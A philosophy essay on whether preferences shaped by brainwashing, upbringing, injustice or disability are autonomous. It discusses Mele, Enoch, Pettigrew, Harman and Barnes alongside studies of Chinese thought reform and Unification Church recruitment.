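Frankfurt accepted what his account implies about Beth. He argued that a manipulator could give someone a new character and leave them responsible for what they then did. Circumstances outside our control shape all of us, and he thought it irrelevant whether those circumstances were natural or part of somebody's plan. Mele can agree that this difference is irrelevant. If lightning had rearranged Beth's brain in the same way, it would have bypassed her capacities just as the dean did. But he denies that every cause outside our control bypasses our capacities. A teacher who got Ann interested in Plato, for example, did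 so by giving her something to think about.

Another argument for structuralism concerns people with no past. If an exact copy of Ann came into existence this morning, it would seem odd to say that the copy's love of philosophy isn't really hers, even though she never developed it. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) discusses whether such cases should lead people who think history matters to require only the *absence* of a certain kind of history. This weaker requirement gives the right result for the copy, because nobody bypassed her capacities. She had none until this morning, whereas Beth had already used hers to reach a different view.

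Mele's view is harder to defend when the brainwashing happened long ago. Suppose a dean had Ann brainwashed at twenty, and she learns of it only at sixty, after writing ten books and turning down several other careers. Few people would say that none of this was her own doing, even if she could never have stopped loving philosophy. This seems to support the structuralist view of responsibility, and perhaps of ownership too.

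But the dean could not use her approval to show that he had improved her. He could have made her equally devoted to golf, and she would have been just as pleased. Even when a desire is fully a person's own, their approval of the change that produced it may not be a reason to think the change was for the better.

It also doesn't follow that somebody should change Beth back. If her old friends hired the same brainwashers to restore her former values, they would bypass the capacities she has now, over her sincere objections. A history constraint can rule out the first treatment without permitting the second.

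### How upbringing differs from indoctrination

Mele's test gives no clear result in Tom's case because a three-year-old has few capacities to bypass. Before children can follow the reasons, ordinary parents also teach them not to hit people, and hope the lesson will last. So neither the method nor the aim of a child's earliest lessons is enough to distinguish upbringing from indoctrination.

The later stages of an upbringing may be more important. Once a child can ask questions, most parents start giving reasons and let the child meet people who disagree with them. Tom's parents had already taught him that questions were a fault, so his early lessons now control how he uses the abilities that might have corrected them. His gratitude at twenty is therefore poor evidence that the founder deserves his devotion, since he would have been grateful for the same upbringing under any founder.

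This is a difference of degree, and many families discourage some questions. A parent who values loyalty more than open-mindedness might also ask why children should learn to criticize what they were taught. One answer is that anybody can be mistaken, and a child who can examine what they were taught has some chance of finding the mistake. This is less controversial than saying that open-mindedness is good in itself, which the parent denies. Tom's parents could accept that anybody can be mistaken and still be sure of the founder, because if they are right about him, examination ought to confirm it.

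### Prisoners in China and Korea

Beth and Tom are fictional, and real attempts at conversion have been much less reliable. Edward Hunter, who published a book about Communist China in 1951, introduced the word "brainwashing" into English. During the Korean War, many Americans feared that the Chinese had found an irresistible way to change prisoners' minds. Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed returning prisoners of war for the US Army, found virtually no ideological conversion among them. In his paper *Brainwashing*, he reports estimates that 10 to 70 per cent of the captured Americans had collaborated, depending on the definition. They had signed peace petitions or made broadcasts, mostly to survive.

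Some civilians whom the Communists jailed in China between 1950 and 1956 were more like Beth. They came out saying that they had been spies and were grateful for their light sentences, though there was no evidence of any spying. "In my heart I knew that I was guilty", one of them said. In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) studied 15 former prisoners, chosen because they had experienced the full force of the treatment. In the most effective prisons, each Westerner shared a cell with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform. These cellmates could treat even taking up too much room while asleep as selfishness, and they criticized him day and night until he made a confession they considered sincere.

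Schein and colleagues divide successful persuasion into three stages. "Unfreezing" weakens the prisoner's existing view of himself, "changing" gives him a new one, and "refreezing" fits it into the rest of his personality and relationships. The prisons were better at the first two. Some prisoners had added Communist opinions to their old ones without reconciling them, and they began to reconsider between a few weeks and a year after their release. A very small group kept their new moral standards, including a greater concern for the poor and less respect for money and ambition, but even they had not transferred their loyalty to the Chinese Communists.

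The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton found similar results among 25 Westerners who had been through the prisons. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he counts only one as a truly successful convert. Three or four years after their release, most were much harsher about Communism than they had been before their arrest. Yet they consistently said they had also benefited from the experience, becoming more confident and more sensitive to other people's feelings. Christman's pianist loves what he learned but hates how he was taught, and these prisoners valued some of the ordeal's effects on them while rejecting the doctrine. So it can be misleading to ask whether someone approves of a change as a whole.

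These people had all returned to societies that rejected what the prisons had taught them. Lifton also interviewed 15 Chinese intellectuals, but they had fled to Hong Kong, so they can't tell us how well thought reform worked on those who stayed. Schein saw enormous outward conformity in China, but thought people's real attitudes had changed unevenly. Many people criticized the government when Mao Zedong briefly invited them to.

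### Guests of the Unification Church

In the 1970s, similar fears arose about the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon had founded in Korea in 1954. Its young Western members, known as Moonies, gave up promising careers to sell flowers in the street, and let Moon choose whom they married. Many parents concluded that the church had brainwashed their children.

The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90 per cent of them did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. She adds that a study of 104 potential recruits in the United States had remarkably similar results. About 4 per cent of the London guests were full-time members two years later, according to *Tuna-fishing Messiah*,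 Sexton's (1984) review of Barker's book on the subject.

Four per cent may still seem high for one weekend, and the church recruited unfairly. Sexton describes how members flattered the guests, never left them alone and withheld important information. Eighteen per cent of American members admitted that they hadn't known it was Moon's church until after they had joined. They might well have resisted if they had known, so Christman's test would cast doubt on their conversions. But most guests were still able to say no, and Barker concluded that joining was much closer to a rational choice than to the result of irresistible brainwashing.

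People who had joined seemed to have no doubts. In 1979 Barker asked 425 members in a questionnaire when they had first accepted that Moon was the Messiah. In *The Unification Church* (2018), she reports that only three said they were still uncertain. She admits that the question was loaded, but there is a more general problem with asking current members. Those who stop believing usually leave, so the ones who remain will be almost unanimous even if few people believe for long.

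Children who grew up in the church were not much more likely to stay. Barker found that a large majority of the first members' adult children had left. Their parents had regarded them as free of original sin and, like Tom's parents, had raised them in the faith from birth. Someone like Tom could exist, but an upbringing like his often doesn't produce such a person.

Some parents of converts paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their beliefs. Many of the children went back to the church more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Most would probably have left on their own if their parents had waited.

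Waiting is often a good test of a convert's approval as well. Approval from someone who has spent some years away from the group, among people who disagree with it, is better evidence than approval from someone who is still inside. But like Elster's reversibility test, waiting can't distinguish a change in which the person learned something from one that was just more thorough, as Beth's was.

Both descriptions may fit the few prisoners whose new convictions lasted. Schein reports that several still believed they had been guilty and that the Communists had treated them leniently, and that some were grateful for the chance to reform. They knew how their captors had changed them, so this was not covert influence in Colburn's sense. One prisoner in *Coercive Persuasion* remembered that in 1948 he had found a man dead of starvation outside a friend's gate. In prison he realized that he had felt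 more annoyance at his spoiled day than sympathy for the man. He was probably right, and it was worth knowing, but other prisoners became just as sure, wrongly, that they had been spies.

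## Preferences formed under injustice

The prisoners in China knew that somebody was trying to change them, but a society can also shape what people want without anyone planning it. Enoch discusses a young woman in a very conservative society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does the same, though nobody forces her to. She prefers it, and she thoroughly approves of her preference.

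The woman in Enoch's example would give her food away even if she could take a fair share without any bad consequences for herself. He distinguishes her from a woman who eats last because it is the best of her bad options, since her in-laws would otherwise throw her out. He admits that outsiders will often find it hard to tell the two apart.

To explain what is wrong, Enoch separates two values that philosophers both call autonomy. A person has *sovereignty* over something if she has the last word on it. She has *nonalienation* to the extent that her own values or deep commitments determine what happens. Suppose a man who is trying to give up smoking reaches for a cigarette, and his sister throws the packet away. His life now fits his commitments better, but she has overridden his sovereignty. The hungry woman has sovereignty, since she decides what she eats, but Enoch thinks she lacks nonalienation.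 Because she seems to be acting on her deepest commitments, he has to show that they are not hers in the sense that nonalienation requires.

### How Enoch reaches his criterion

On Frankfurt's hierarchical account, approving of a preference makes it a person's own, so the woman would be fully autonomous. Enoch draws the opposite conclusion. If some part of her wanted to rebel, we could say that her society had not completely defeated her. No part of her does, so her endorsement may only reflect how deep the oppression goes. Frankfurt could reply that a woman with no contrary desires has no other self for the custom to oppress. Enoch finds this reply consistent but depressing, because it implies that oppression stops reducing a person's autonomy once it succeeds completely. He would accept it only if he had no better option. Christman's test does not help him, because a woman who learned the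 custom as a child would not have resisted learning it.

We might say instead that her preference isn't autonomous because its content is so bad for her. Enoch has three objections to content constraints of this kind:

1. Someone could use unjust means to improve a person's preferences. If brainwashers made a cruel man kind, he would want better things than before, but his kindness would still not be autonomous.
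2. Any preference could be autonomous in some setting. A woman might go hungry out of love for her husband in a society where nobody expects it of wives. This may be unwise, but it seems to be her own choice.
3. The original example troubles us much less once we take away the oppressive society, so the content doesn't seem to be what troubled us.

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, supports the second point with Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", who took the leg if there was chicken and sat in the draught if there was one. Pettigrew thinks that if a man in a fairly equal society became this unselfish after careful reflection, we would find him strange but almost laudable.

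These objections are convincing about autonomy, but they don't show that going hungry is good for the woman. Nussbaum could therefore accept all three and still insist that the woman should be able to eat properly.

If a preference's content doesn't explain the problem, its history might. Every preference has causes outside the person, so we need to know which causes matter. Enoch considers listing the ones that do, such as coercion and manipulation, in morally neutral terms. But it isn't clear that anyone has coerced or manipulated the woman. He also doubts that we can define coercion without appealing to morality. A mugger and a shopkeeper both tell you that you will go without something unless you pay, and the obvious difference is that you already have a right to what the mugger threatens to take. Even a good list wouldn't explain why these causes belong on it and others don't.

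Enoch therefore proposes a history constraint that is openly moral. A preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions that violated the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way. The loss of autonomy is greater if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in forming the preference. He doesn't offer this as a definition of autonomy, since false beliefs and inner conflict can also reduce it. If the woman would have gone hungry out of love even without the injustice, he thinks her preference may still be autonomous.

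### The stolen grapes and the kidnapped pianist

Aesop's fox may have been irrational to lose his taste for the grapes, but nobody wronged him, so Enoch's criterion gives us no reason to call his new preference nonautonomous. Enoch then changes the story. The fox has a right to some grapes and could easily have eaten them, but Aesop takes them away for the sake of his fable. If the fox now comes to prefer going without, his preference isn't autonomous, even though the two foxes could have exactly the same thoughts and feelings. So if a farmer fences off her vine and a fox stops wanting the grapes, we have to know whether he had a right to them before we can tell whether his new preference is autonomous.

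An injustice can also cause a preference without making it less autonomous. Suppose a kidnapper locks a woman in a room for years with a piano and little else. She comes to love playing and keeps it up after her release. She might never have touched a piano without the kidnapping, but Enoch thinks her love of playing is as autonomous as anyone's. He explains that injustice undermines a preference's autonomy only if the preference is sensitive to the conditions being unjust, and that their injustice is irrelevant to why she likes the piano. He admits that he can't say exactly what the "appropriate way" is, and relies on our often recognizing an inappropriate one when we see it.

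His explanation fits the pianist better than the fox. She would have come to love playing even if a snowstorm had trapped her with the piano. But the fox would also have stopped wanting grapes if a storm had destroyed them, so his preference doesn't seem sensitive to the injustice either. Enoch could say that the fox has come to accept what wronged him, the loss of his grapes, whereas the pianist hasn't come to accept being locked up. If she had learned to prefer the room to freedom, her case would be like the fox's. This version also covers the hungry woman, who has come to accept going without food she has a right to.

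Enoch leaves one way for approval to matter. A person may make a nonautonomous preference her own by endorsing it later, perhaps once she understands how injustice produced it. But if the hungry woman learns the history of the custom and still approves because good wives don't complain, she may only be repeating another lesson from the same upbringing. Enoch thinks some recursive condition is necessary, so that the motives behind the endorsement must be autonomous too. We could ask the same question about those motives, as we did about Tom's standards at twelve, seven and three. An adult who has since lived elsewhere has more to draw on than Tom did, but Enoch doesn't say how much is enough.

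### Having had an alternative

Enoch says he is following Terlazzo, who argues in *Adaptive preferences and children's options* that a preference is autonomous only if the person who developed it had encountered alternatives that were both live and valuable. Roughly, a live alternative is one she could seriously imagine taking up. She can still choose something worse than these alternatives. The hungry woman's preference would meet this condition if she had grown up knowing that she could eat properly and still be a respected wife, and had preferred to go hungry anyway.

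The two tests can give different results. Suppose a girl grows up on a remote island where everybody has to fish for a living, through nobody's fault, and she comes to want nothing else. If she has no desires that conflict with this one, Enoch would find no injustice and perhaps no lack of autonomy. Terlazzo would say that she hasn't had a proper choice. Terlazzo seems right that the girl is missing something, though Enoch also seems right that nobody has wronged her.

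Terlazzo also wants to treat people who have suffered deprivation as authorities on their own good. She argues that Nussbaum's approach, on one reading, would make this impossible. Two women might both believe, after much thought, that women should not go to school, though one went to a good school and the other never had the chance. If we distrust a preference because of both its content and its origin in deprivation, we will defer to the first woman but not the second, who can regain our trust only by changing her mind. Terlazzo says this holds her preference "hostage" and adds an insult to the deprivation she has already suffered. On Terlazzo's own view, the second woman needs good alternatives and a chance to think about them, and may then keep her opinion.

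### Good preferences from unjust societies

Pettigrew thinks Enoch's criterion counts too many preferences as nonautonomous. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who likes to solve his problems alone. The man can't stop police intimidation or attacks in the street by himself, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Over time the group's work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. Even if he could now defeat homophobia on his own, he would rather do it with his friends. Oppression shaped this preference directly, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous.

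Pettigrew's other example is a society that believes men have innate wisdom, so nobody criticizes or punishes boys. Parents give girls plenty of freedom but correct them when they are selfish, cruel or violent. The men grow up with bad values and the women with good ones. The society treats women unjustly, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's good values lack autonomy.

Enoch could answer the first example by appealing to the phrase "appropriate way". The activist has not come to accept police intimidation, and his new preference is for a way of fighting it. If the criterion applies only to people who have adapted to the wrong itself, it does not apply to the activist.

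The second example is harder. Enoch's first objection to content constraints was that unjust means can produce good preferences that aren't autonomous, so he might accept these women's values as an example. But he could also deny that the injustice shaped their values. The girls' parents were right to correct them for hitting their brothers, and parents in a just society would have done the same. The injustice lay in thinking that only girls needed correcting. This seems a better answer, but it makes the criterion difficult to apply, because we have to decide which part of an unjust upbringing shaped their values.

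### How the pressure works

Pettigrew returned to this problem in a 2026 journal article, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, and a post of the same name on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). He now argues that unjust pressure can produce preferences in several ways, and that the mechanism determines how much a person's consent is worth. Three of his cases involve someone who offers a friend an ornament, a patient who agrees to surgery that could cure or kill her, and Holt, who never wanted children.

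| | The pressure | How the preference forms | Does consent count fully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The giver | Family or society punishes her for wanting things for herself | She becomes truly unselfish, which is safer than pretending | No |
| The patient | Novels, films, schools and parents teach that only productive lives have value | She believes this and comes to want only a productive life | No |
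| Holt | Stigma, material penalties and a partner's demands push Holt into having a child | Attention to the child changes how Holt sees being a parent | Yes, if Holt later agrees to a second child |

Pettigrew explains the difference by how free each mechanism leaves a person to make up their own mind. The threat of punishment left the giver little *room* to decide what to want. The patient may have had room, but she lacked the *resources*, because she had come across almost no other way of thinking about illness and work. Holt had to spend time with the child but could still decide what to think of it. Holt had once found imaginative play dull and repetitive, but came to see it as a way of forming a bond. Holt also came to see telling the child off, which had seemed authoritarian, as a way of helping the child discover who they were.

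Pettigrew compares Holt to a mother-in-law in an example from the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. The mother-in-law first considers her son's wife unpolished and undignified. She then thinks about her more carefully and finds her refreshingly simple and spontaneous, which can happen without any change in the younger woman.

The hungry woman's case depends on details Enoch left open. If she learned to prefer hunger because her society made other wives suffer for eating, she resembles the giver. If everyone she had ever met told her that women need less, she resembles the patient. She would be more like Holt if nobody had punished or misled her, and she had come to value the sacrifice by watching what the extra food did for her family. But the food is more than they need, so watching closely would probably give her a reason against the sacrifice.

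Attention may not be enough to distinguish Holt from the others. In the Chinese prisons, cellmates made a man attend to his selfishness day and night, and this could lead to a true insight or a false confession. Pettigrew can say that the prisoner was not free to reach a conclusion his captors thought wrong. But a parent who comes to hate being a parent can't return the child, and in Holt's society would face stigma for admitting the hatred. Holt therefore has some of the giver's motive for adapting. Pettigrew tells us that attention caused Holt's change, but a real parent might not know how much of the change came from attention and how much from having no way out.

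Even if Holt's new values are fully Holt's own, they don't excuse the partner. Holt agreed to the first child to escape penalties and could not have known then how it would turn out. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for them from another, because some experiences transform the people who have them. If so, we can accept Holt's present happiness as genuine and still say Holt had good reason to resist earlier.

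### What follows for consent

Consent can make what would otherwise be a theft a gift. Enoch thinks it has this power mainly because autonomy is valuable, since we could hardly run our own lives if we couldn't permit other people to do things. This gives him a reason to think consent is weaker when it comes from a nonautonomous preference.

Enoch returns to the teenager who gave up composing for philosophy. Suppose she offers you her musical instruments. If she simply lacked the talent to be a composer, you may take them, even if she has irrationally talked herself out of caring about music. But if she prefers philosophy because somebody lied to her about her talent, her offer may not have the full force of consent. Enoch thinks this is true even if somebody else told the lie, although you might not be to blame if you didn't know about it.

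The hungry woman's husband therefore can't justify eating her share by pointing out that she wants him to. But this doesn't mean anyone may force her to eat. Enoch concludes only that one important reason against interfering, respect for nonalienation, is weak or absent in her case. She still has sovereignty over her meals. Interventions also have serious drawbacks and often fail, and outsiders may be wrong about why she goes hungry. Enoch deferred the question of sovereignty's weight to a follow-up article, *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022).

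Consent also covers less than people sometimes claim. John Stuart Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but opposed using force to end it, because it was "voluntary on the part of the women concerned in it". Enoch replies that a woman who chooses to be a man's third wife over staying single in her community has consented to the marriage given that alternative, but not to having only those two options. The state could therefore leave her marriage alone and still try to give her daughters more choices.

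Refusing is harder for Pettigrew's surgeon than declining an ornament that a friend offers you for the wrong reasons, because the patient's illness will get worse if she is turned away. Pettigrew thinks operating would be wrong to some degree, but refusing would also override the patient's wishes. His account suggests that the surgeon could first supply what the patient's upbringing left out, for example by arranging for her to meet people who can no longer work and are glad to be alive. If she still wanted the operation, her consent would count for more, and she would also have had the kind of live alternative that Terlazzo requires.

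### Who decides what is unjust?

Anyone who uses Enoch's criterion needs to know what counts as an injustice. He accepts that a full account of autonomy will need a full theory of justice, but thinks we can often rely on clear examples of injustice without one. On a demanding theory of justice, many of our preferences will be less than fully autonomous. Enoch finds this sad but not implausible, and blames politics and perhaps the human condition.

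His clear examples may not be clear to everyone. Suppose the hungry woman's village asks her mother-in-law, who went hungry for the same reason when she was young, whether the custom is unjust. She thinks carefully and answers that a wife who eats her fill is taking what she owes her husband. If she applies Enoch's criterion correctly, she will conclude that the younger woman's preference is autonomous. Tom, who grew up in the sect, could use the criterion against outsiders. He may believe that every child has a right to learn about the founder, and that people who grew up without this knowledge have suffered an injustice that explains their indifference.

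Enoch can reply that they are both wrong. As a moral realist, he believes that moral truths don't depend on what anybody thinks. A doctor who has learned that fever is healthy will misdiagnose patients, but the patients are still ill, and we wouldn't blame the definition of illness. Enoch can also say that the mother-in-law's opinion is suspect, because his criterion covers people's principles as well as their preferences. This will not persuade her, since it assumes that the custom is unjust, and Tom can call Enoch's principles suspect in the same way. The criterion may correctly describe what is wrong with a preference, but people who have learned the wrong view of justice can't use it to find their mistake.

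Someone who explains justice by what improved people would want can't give Enoch's reply so easily. They would have to know which changes are improvements before they could say what is unjust, but the criterion was supposed to help them identify those improvements.

Pettigrew raises a further doubt, about whether there is always a fact for anyone to get wrong. He imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others, and the roles open to men reward self-interest. Women become moderately unselfish and men moderately selfish, and everyone gets what they want. Pettigrew thinks that whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether it satisfies preferences that are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, whether they are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. If nothing else settles the matter, two answers are equally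 consistent:

- The society is unjust, so the women's preferences are not autonomous, so satisfying them does not make the society just.
- The society is just, so the women's preferences are autonomous, and since it satisfies them, nobody has a complaint.

Enoch already says that we must not define the injustice by the damage it does to the preference we are judging. To avoid this circularity, he needs another reason to call the society unjust. He could say that women have a right to choose from the same roles as men, and that closing those roles to women wrongs them whether or not they want the roles. Someone who thinks justice is only a matter of satisfying people's autonomous preferences can't say this, and would have no way to choose between the two answers.

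## Being glad afterwards: deafness, disability and early motherhood

Pettigrew's Holt came to value being a parent after other people pushed Holt into it. Many parents are just as glad of their children even though nobody pressured or misled them, and their gladness seems reasonable. But it may not show that they were right to have a child when they did.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a choice between working on a paper one evening and going to the cinema. She realizes that if she works, she will be glad of it the next day, and concludes that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, and people also use it for larger decisions, such as choosing between a lucrative job and one that leaves time for their family. Harman then imagines other people who reason the same way.

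Stevie's parents have just learned that their baby is deaf. They could give him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve and would let him understand speech. But they have deaf friends who value Deaf culture and don't wish they had grown up hearing, which would have made them very different people. If the parents decide against the implant, deafness will help shape Stevie's character and friendships. They will love him as he turns out and be glad of their decision, so they conclude that they should not give him the implant.

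A girl of fourteen is thinking of having a baby. She knows having one now would make a good education much harder to get, and that motherhood would be easier when she was older. But if she conceives now, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Someone else is thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She enjoys challenging authority and doesn't mind being what others call lazy. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value these changes.

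Harman thinks that the girl should wait and that Stevie's parents should choose the implant, though she acknowledges that her view about the implant is controversial. She sets aside cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence, as when a drug makes someone happy with choices that are ruining her life. We can't dismiss the girl's future love for her child on these grounds.

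### Glad either way

All these people can also predict that they would be glad of the opposite choice.

| The choice | If they go ahead | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Having a baby at fourteen | She loves this child and is glad she didn't wait | She has another child, Tommy, in her twenties and is glad she waited |
| Giving Stevie the implant | His parents love the hearing man he becomes and are glad they chose it | They love the deaf man he becomes and are glad they refused it |
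| Joining the Army Reserves | She values her new discipline and is glad she joined | She still likes challenging authority and is glad she stayed out |

Harman uses this to prove that something must be wrong with the reasoning, at least sometimes. In the girl's case, the proof goes as follows:

1. If she conceives now, she will be glad she did, so she should conceive now.
2. If she waits, she will be glad she waited, so she should wait.
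3. She can't do both, so at least one of these inferences is bad.

Both choices are self-ratifying, like the three procedures that could have changed Mara's values. But the person here is reasonable whichever way she turns out, and nobody has tampered with her values, so we can't blame a drug, as we were tempted to in Mara's case.

We might try to avoid the contradiction by concluding only that being glad of a choice shows it was reasonable. Then the girl would be reasonable whether she conceived now or waited. Harman rejects this too, because the girl's life would go so much better if she waited that conceiving now would be unreasonable, as an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see.

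Choosing whatever one would be *more* glad about doesn't help either. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and is only just making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, so she shouldn't have one. But if she did, she would find the thought of that child's not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence. She would be more glad about having the child because people feel more passionately about their children than about their household budgets.

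### Reflection for Desires

The proof doesn't explain where the reasoning goes wrong. Harman suggests that it relies on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*, according to which a person should now prefer that something be true if she reasonably believes two things:

- in the future she will reasonably prefer that it be true;
- she won't then be "in a worse epistemic or evaluative position", meaning that she will be no worse placed to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

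Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. Suppose you know that by this evening you will reasonably be 90 per cent confident that a bridge is unsafe, and that your evidence will be at least as good as it is now. It would be odd to wait until then to become that confident, because you should treat your later self as an expert on the bridge.

The condition about being no worse placed excludes people confused by a drug, but it doesn't exclude the girl. At thirty she will know more about motherhood than she does now, and will probably be a better judge of what matters. Reflection for Desires therefore implies that she should prefer to conceive if she has already decided to, and to wait if she has decided to wait. Harman concludes that the principle is false, because a fourteen-year-old should not prefer to have a baby now.

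Her explanation is that a person's reasonable preferences can change even if her knowledge and judgment stay the same. The truth about the bridge is the same this morning as this evening, and we always aim at the truth in our beliefs, but we don't always aim at what is best in our preferences, because they can also depend on whom we love. At thirty, the mother may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish her child away. At fourteen she has no child to love, so she doesn't yet have the reason that will make her later preference reasonable.

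Harman insists that the mother's preference is reasonable in itself, and not merely good for her to have. The mother prefers a world with her child in it because of the child, so her reason concerns the thing she prefers, unlike the fox's reason for giving up on grapes.

If the girl waits, she will have a different child, so waiting can't make her actual child better off. Stevie, by contrast, would have been the same person with the implant, though with a very different character, and Harman thinks he would have been better off. She therefore has to defend a stronger claim, that his parents can reasonably prefer how he turned out while accepting that the alternative would have been better for everyone concerned, including him. She doesn't think that love makes every such preference reasonable. Parents may love their daughter and still wish that she had never gone through a terrible ordeal,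 even if it helped to form her character. Harman gives no general rule for distinguishing cases like deafness from cases like the ordeal.

The recruit in the army example will be glad because she will no longer identify with the lazy rebel she used to be, not because there is a new person for her to love. Harman counts this change, along with love and attachment, among the facts that can defeat the inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". Where no such fact applies, she thinks the inference is usually good. For example, someone who works on a paper tonight will be glad tomorrow because it is finished, and finishing it is also why working tonight is the right choice.

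### Affirming what was unjustified

In his 2013 book *The View from Here*, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace also discusses a woman who had a child very young. Blumenthal-Barby explains in *The Impossibility of Regret* that Wallace thinks the woman's attachment to her child makes it impossible for her to regret the decision, although she can see that it was unjustified. Other philosophers had found these attitudes hard to reconcile, but Wallace thinks people commonly hold both, because affirming something in retrospect is different from judging that it was justified.

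A simpler example, from the London Review of Books' review of *The View from Here*, involves no attachment to another person. Someone carelessly oversleeps and misses a flight, and the plane crashes. He can be very glad that he overslept without thinking that it was sensible.

Wallace goes further than Harman. He describes an "affirmation dynamic", which commits people who affirm their lives to affirming whatever in the past was necessary for their present outlook. He accepts that this can include "objectively lamentable" things (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Jones, in *Regret and Affirmation*, objects that people would then have to affirm historical atrocities. Many families exist only because a war brought two people together, and it seems possible to love one's grandchildren without being glad of the war. But even if Wallace is right about how far affirmation extends, his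 view gives us no reason to treat it as a sign that what we affirm was good, because if love for a grandchild can commit someone to affirming a war, it can commit them to affirming almost anything.

Wallace applies the distinction to disability. A deaf adult whose work and friendships depend on being deaf can be glad to be deaf and, without contradiction, choose for her children to hear. He suspects that some of the Deaf community's resistance to implants comes from confusing the two points of view. Harman similarly describes deaf advocates who argue that because they are reasonably glad to be deaf, everyone should have been glad of their deafness when they were babies. She replies that people can now value them as they are, but that when they were babies, deafness had not yet made them the people whom others can now value.

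This reply is convincing, but it rebuts only one argument for leaving babies deaf. Blumenthal-Barby points out that the young mother's decision may be fairly clearly unjustified, but that the right decision in cases of disability is much less clear.

### Whether deafness is worse

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, agrees with Harman that Stevie's parents reason badly, but thinks they may have reached the right decision. She points out that parents who choose the implant because they will be glad of it reason just as badly. This matters because nine out of ten deaf children have hearing parents, who may find it easy to imagine being glad of a hearing child. The parents also can't leave the choice to Stevie, because doctors generally think implants work best before the age of three.

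Harman argues that deafness limits a person's possibilities in important ways, and that Deaf culture doesn't make up for this. Howard doubts that closing some possibilities and opening others makes a life worse overall. She adds that many of the hardships of deafness come from how other people treat it. According to a history she cites, deafness was not a disability on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, from the seventeenth century to the early twentieth.

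Harman doesn't think parents should remove every trait that will make a child's life harder. She denies that they should change a child's race or sexual orientation to spare the child from prejudice, even if they could. She suggests that deafness is different because most of its burdens don't arise from prejudice, though she calls this a hard question and admits that society could relieve some of those burdens but doesn't.

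Howard prefers to ask how the child would feel about each option. Her example is a story told by the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. When he was a boy, he said, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The old man was evidently grateful, but few people will think his father was justified.

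Howard thinks the father should have noticed that breaking the boy's legs would restrict what he could do, since that was his aim. The boy's later gratitude might therefore be a way of coping with having few options. If his father had left his legs alone, the boy would have been glad of that too, and nobody would have had reason to suspect his gladness. So the boy's future attitudes favour not breaking his legs. Stevie's parents, by contrast, can reasonably expect him to be glad of either decision, so Howard thinks they have to decide on grounds other than his future attitudes.

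This gives the right result for the clown, but it depends on a judgement about options. Howard thinks a mother can reasonably deny that going without an implant will significantly restrict what Stevie can do with his life. Harman would say it will, and could then be as suspicious of Stevie's gladness as Howard is of the clown's. So comparing future attitudes only reduces the need to decide which life is better.

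### When outsiders call contentment adaptive

Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, argues that critics assume what they are trying to prove if they claim that deaf people are glad to be deaf only because they have made the best of it, as the fox did with the grapes. Suppose we ask deaf people whether being deaf is bad for them, and many say that it isn't. A critic who discounts their answer as an adaptive preference, on the grounds that they have learned to like something bad, has already assumed an answer to the question we asked.

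The critic could use a more neutral definition, such as Enoch's, which depends on feasibility and doesn't assume that deafness is bad. But the critic then needs evidence that deaf people prefer being deaf *because* they can't hear, and someone deaf from birth may have had no earlier preference to revise. It is also unclear why only deaf people should be suspected of having adaptive preferences, since most hearing people have never had a serious chance to live as members of a Deaf community and have every reason to be content with what they have.

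In the interview *New Podcast Release*, from Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer, Barnes denies only that physical disability has the robust connection with being worse off that people often assume. She compares it with having children, which can be one of the most rewarding things in a person's life or ruin it, depending on the circumstances. A critic could accept that some disabled people are no worse off and still think that most are. But the critic would need evidence for this, and couldn't discount disabled people's reports simply because they contradict that view.

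Her argument also creates a difficulty for Nussbaum, whose list of capabilities includes bodily health and the use of the senses. Nussbaum was most confident about items, such as literacy, for which preferences change in only one direction, and deafness doesn't fit this pattern if Stevie would be glad of either outcome. The philosopher Jessica Begon suggests a more modest position for capability theorists, that a preference may be an unreliable guide to what society owes a person even if it is rational and a good guide to that person's interests. On this view, a deaf patient who is content to manage without a sign-language interpreter may still be entitled to one, and capability theorists can say so without faulting her judgement.

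### Satisfaction and preference after disability

Many disabled people rate their lives highly. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed a small sample of 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said that their quality of life was good or excellent. Both those who rated it highly and those who rated it poorly attributed their rating to how well they had balanced body, mind and spirit and to their relationships with other people.

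Other results depend on who takes part. An Irish study, *Self-rated health and quality of life in adults attending regional disability services*, compared people using disability centres with the general population. The 247 adults with intellectual disabilities rated their quality of life significantly higher than the general population did, while the 180 with physical or sensory disabilities rated theirs significantly lower. So disabled people are not always as satisfied as everyone else.

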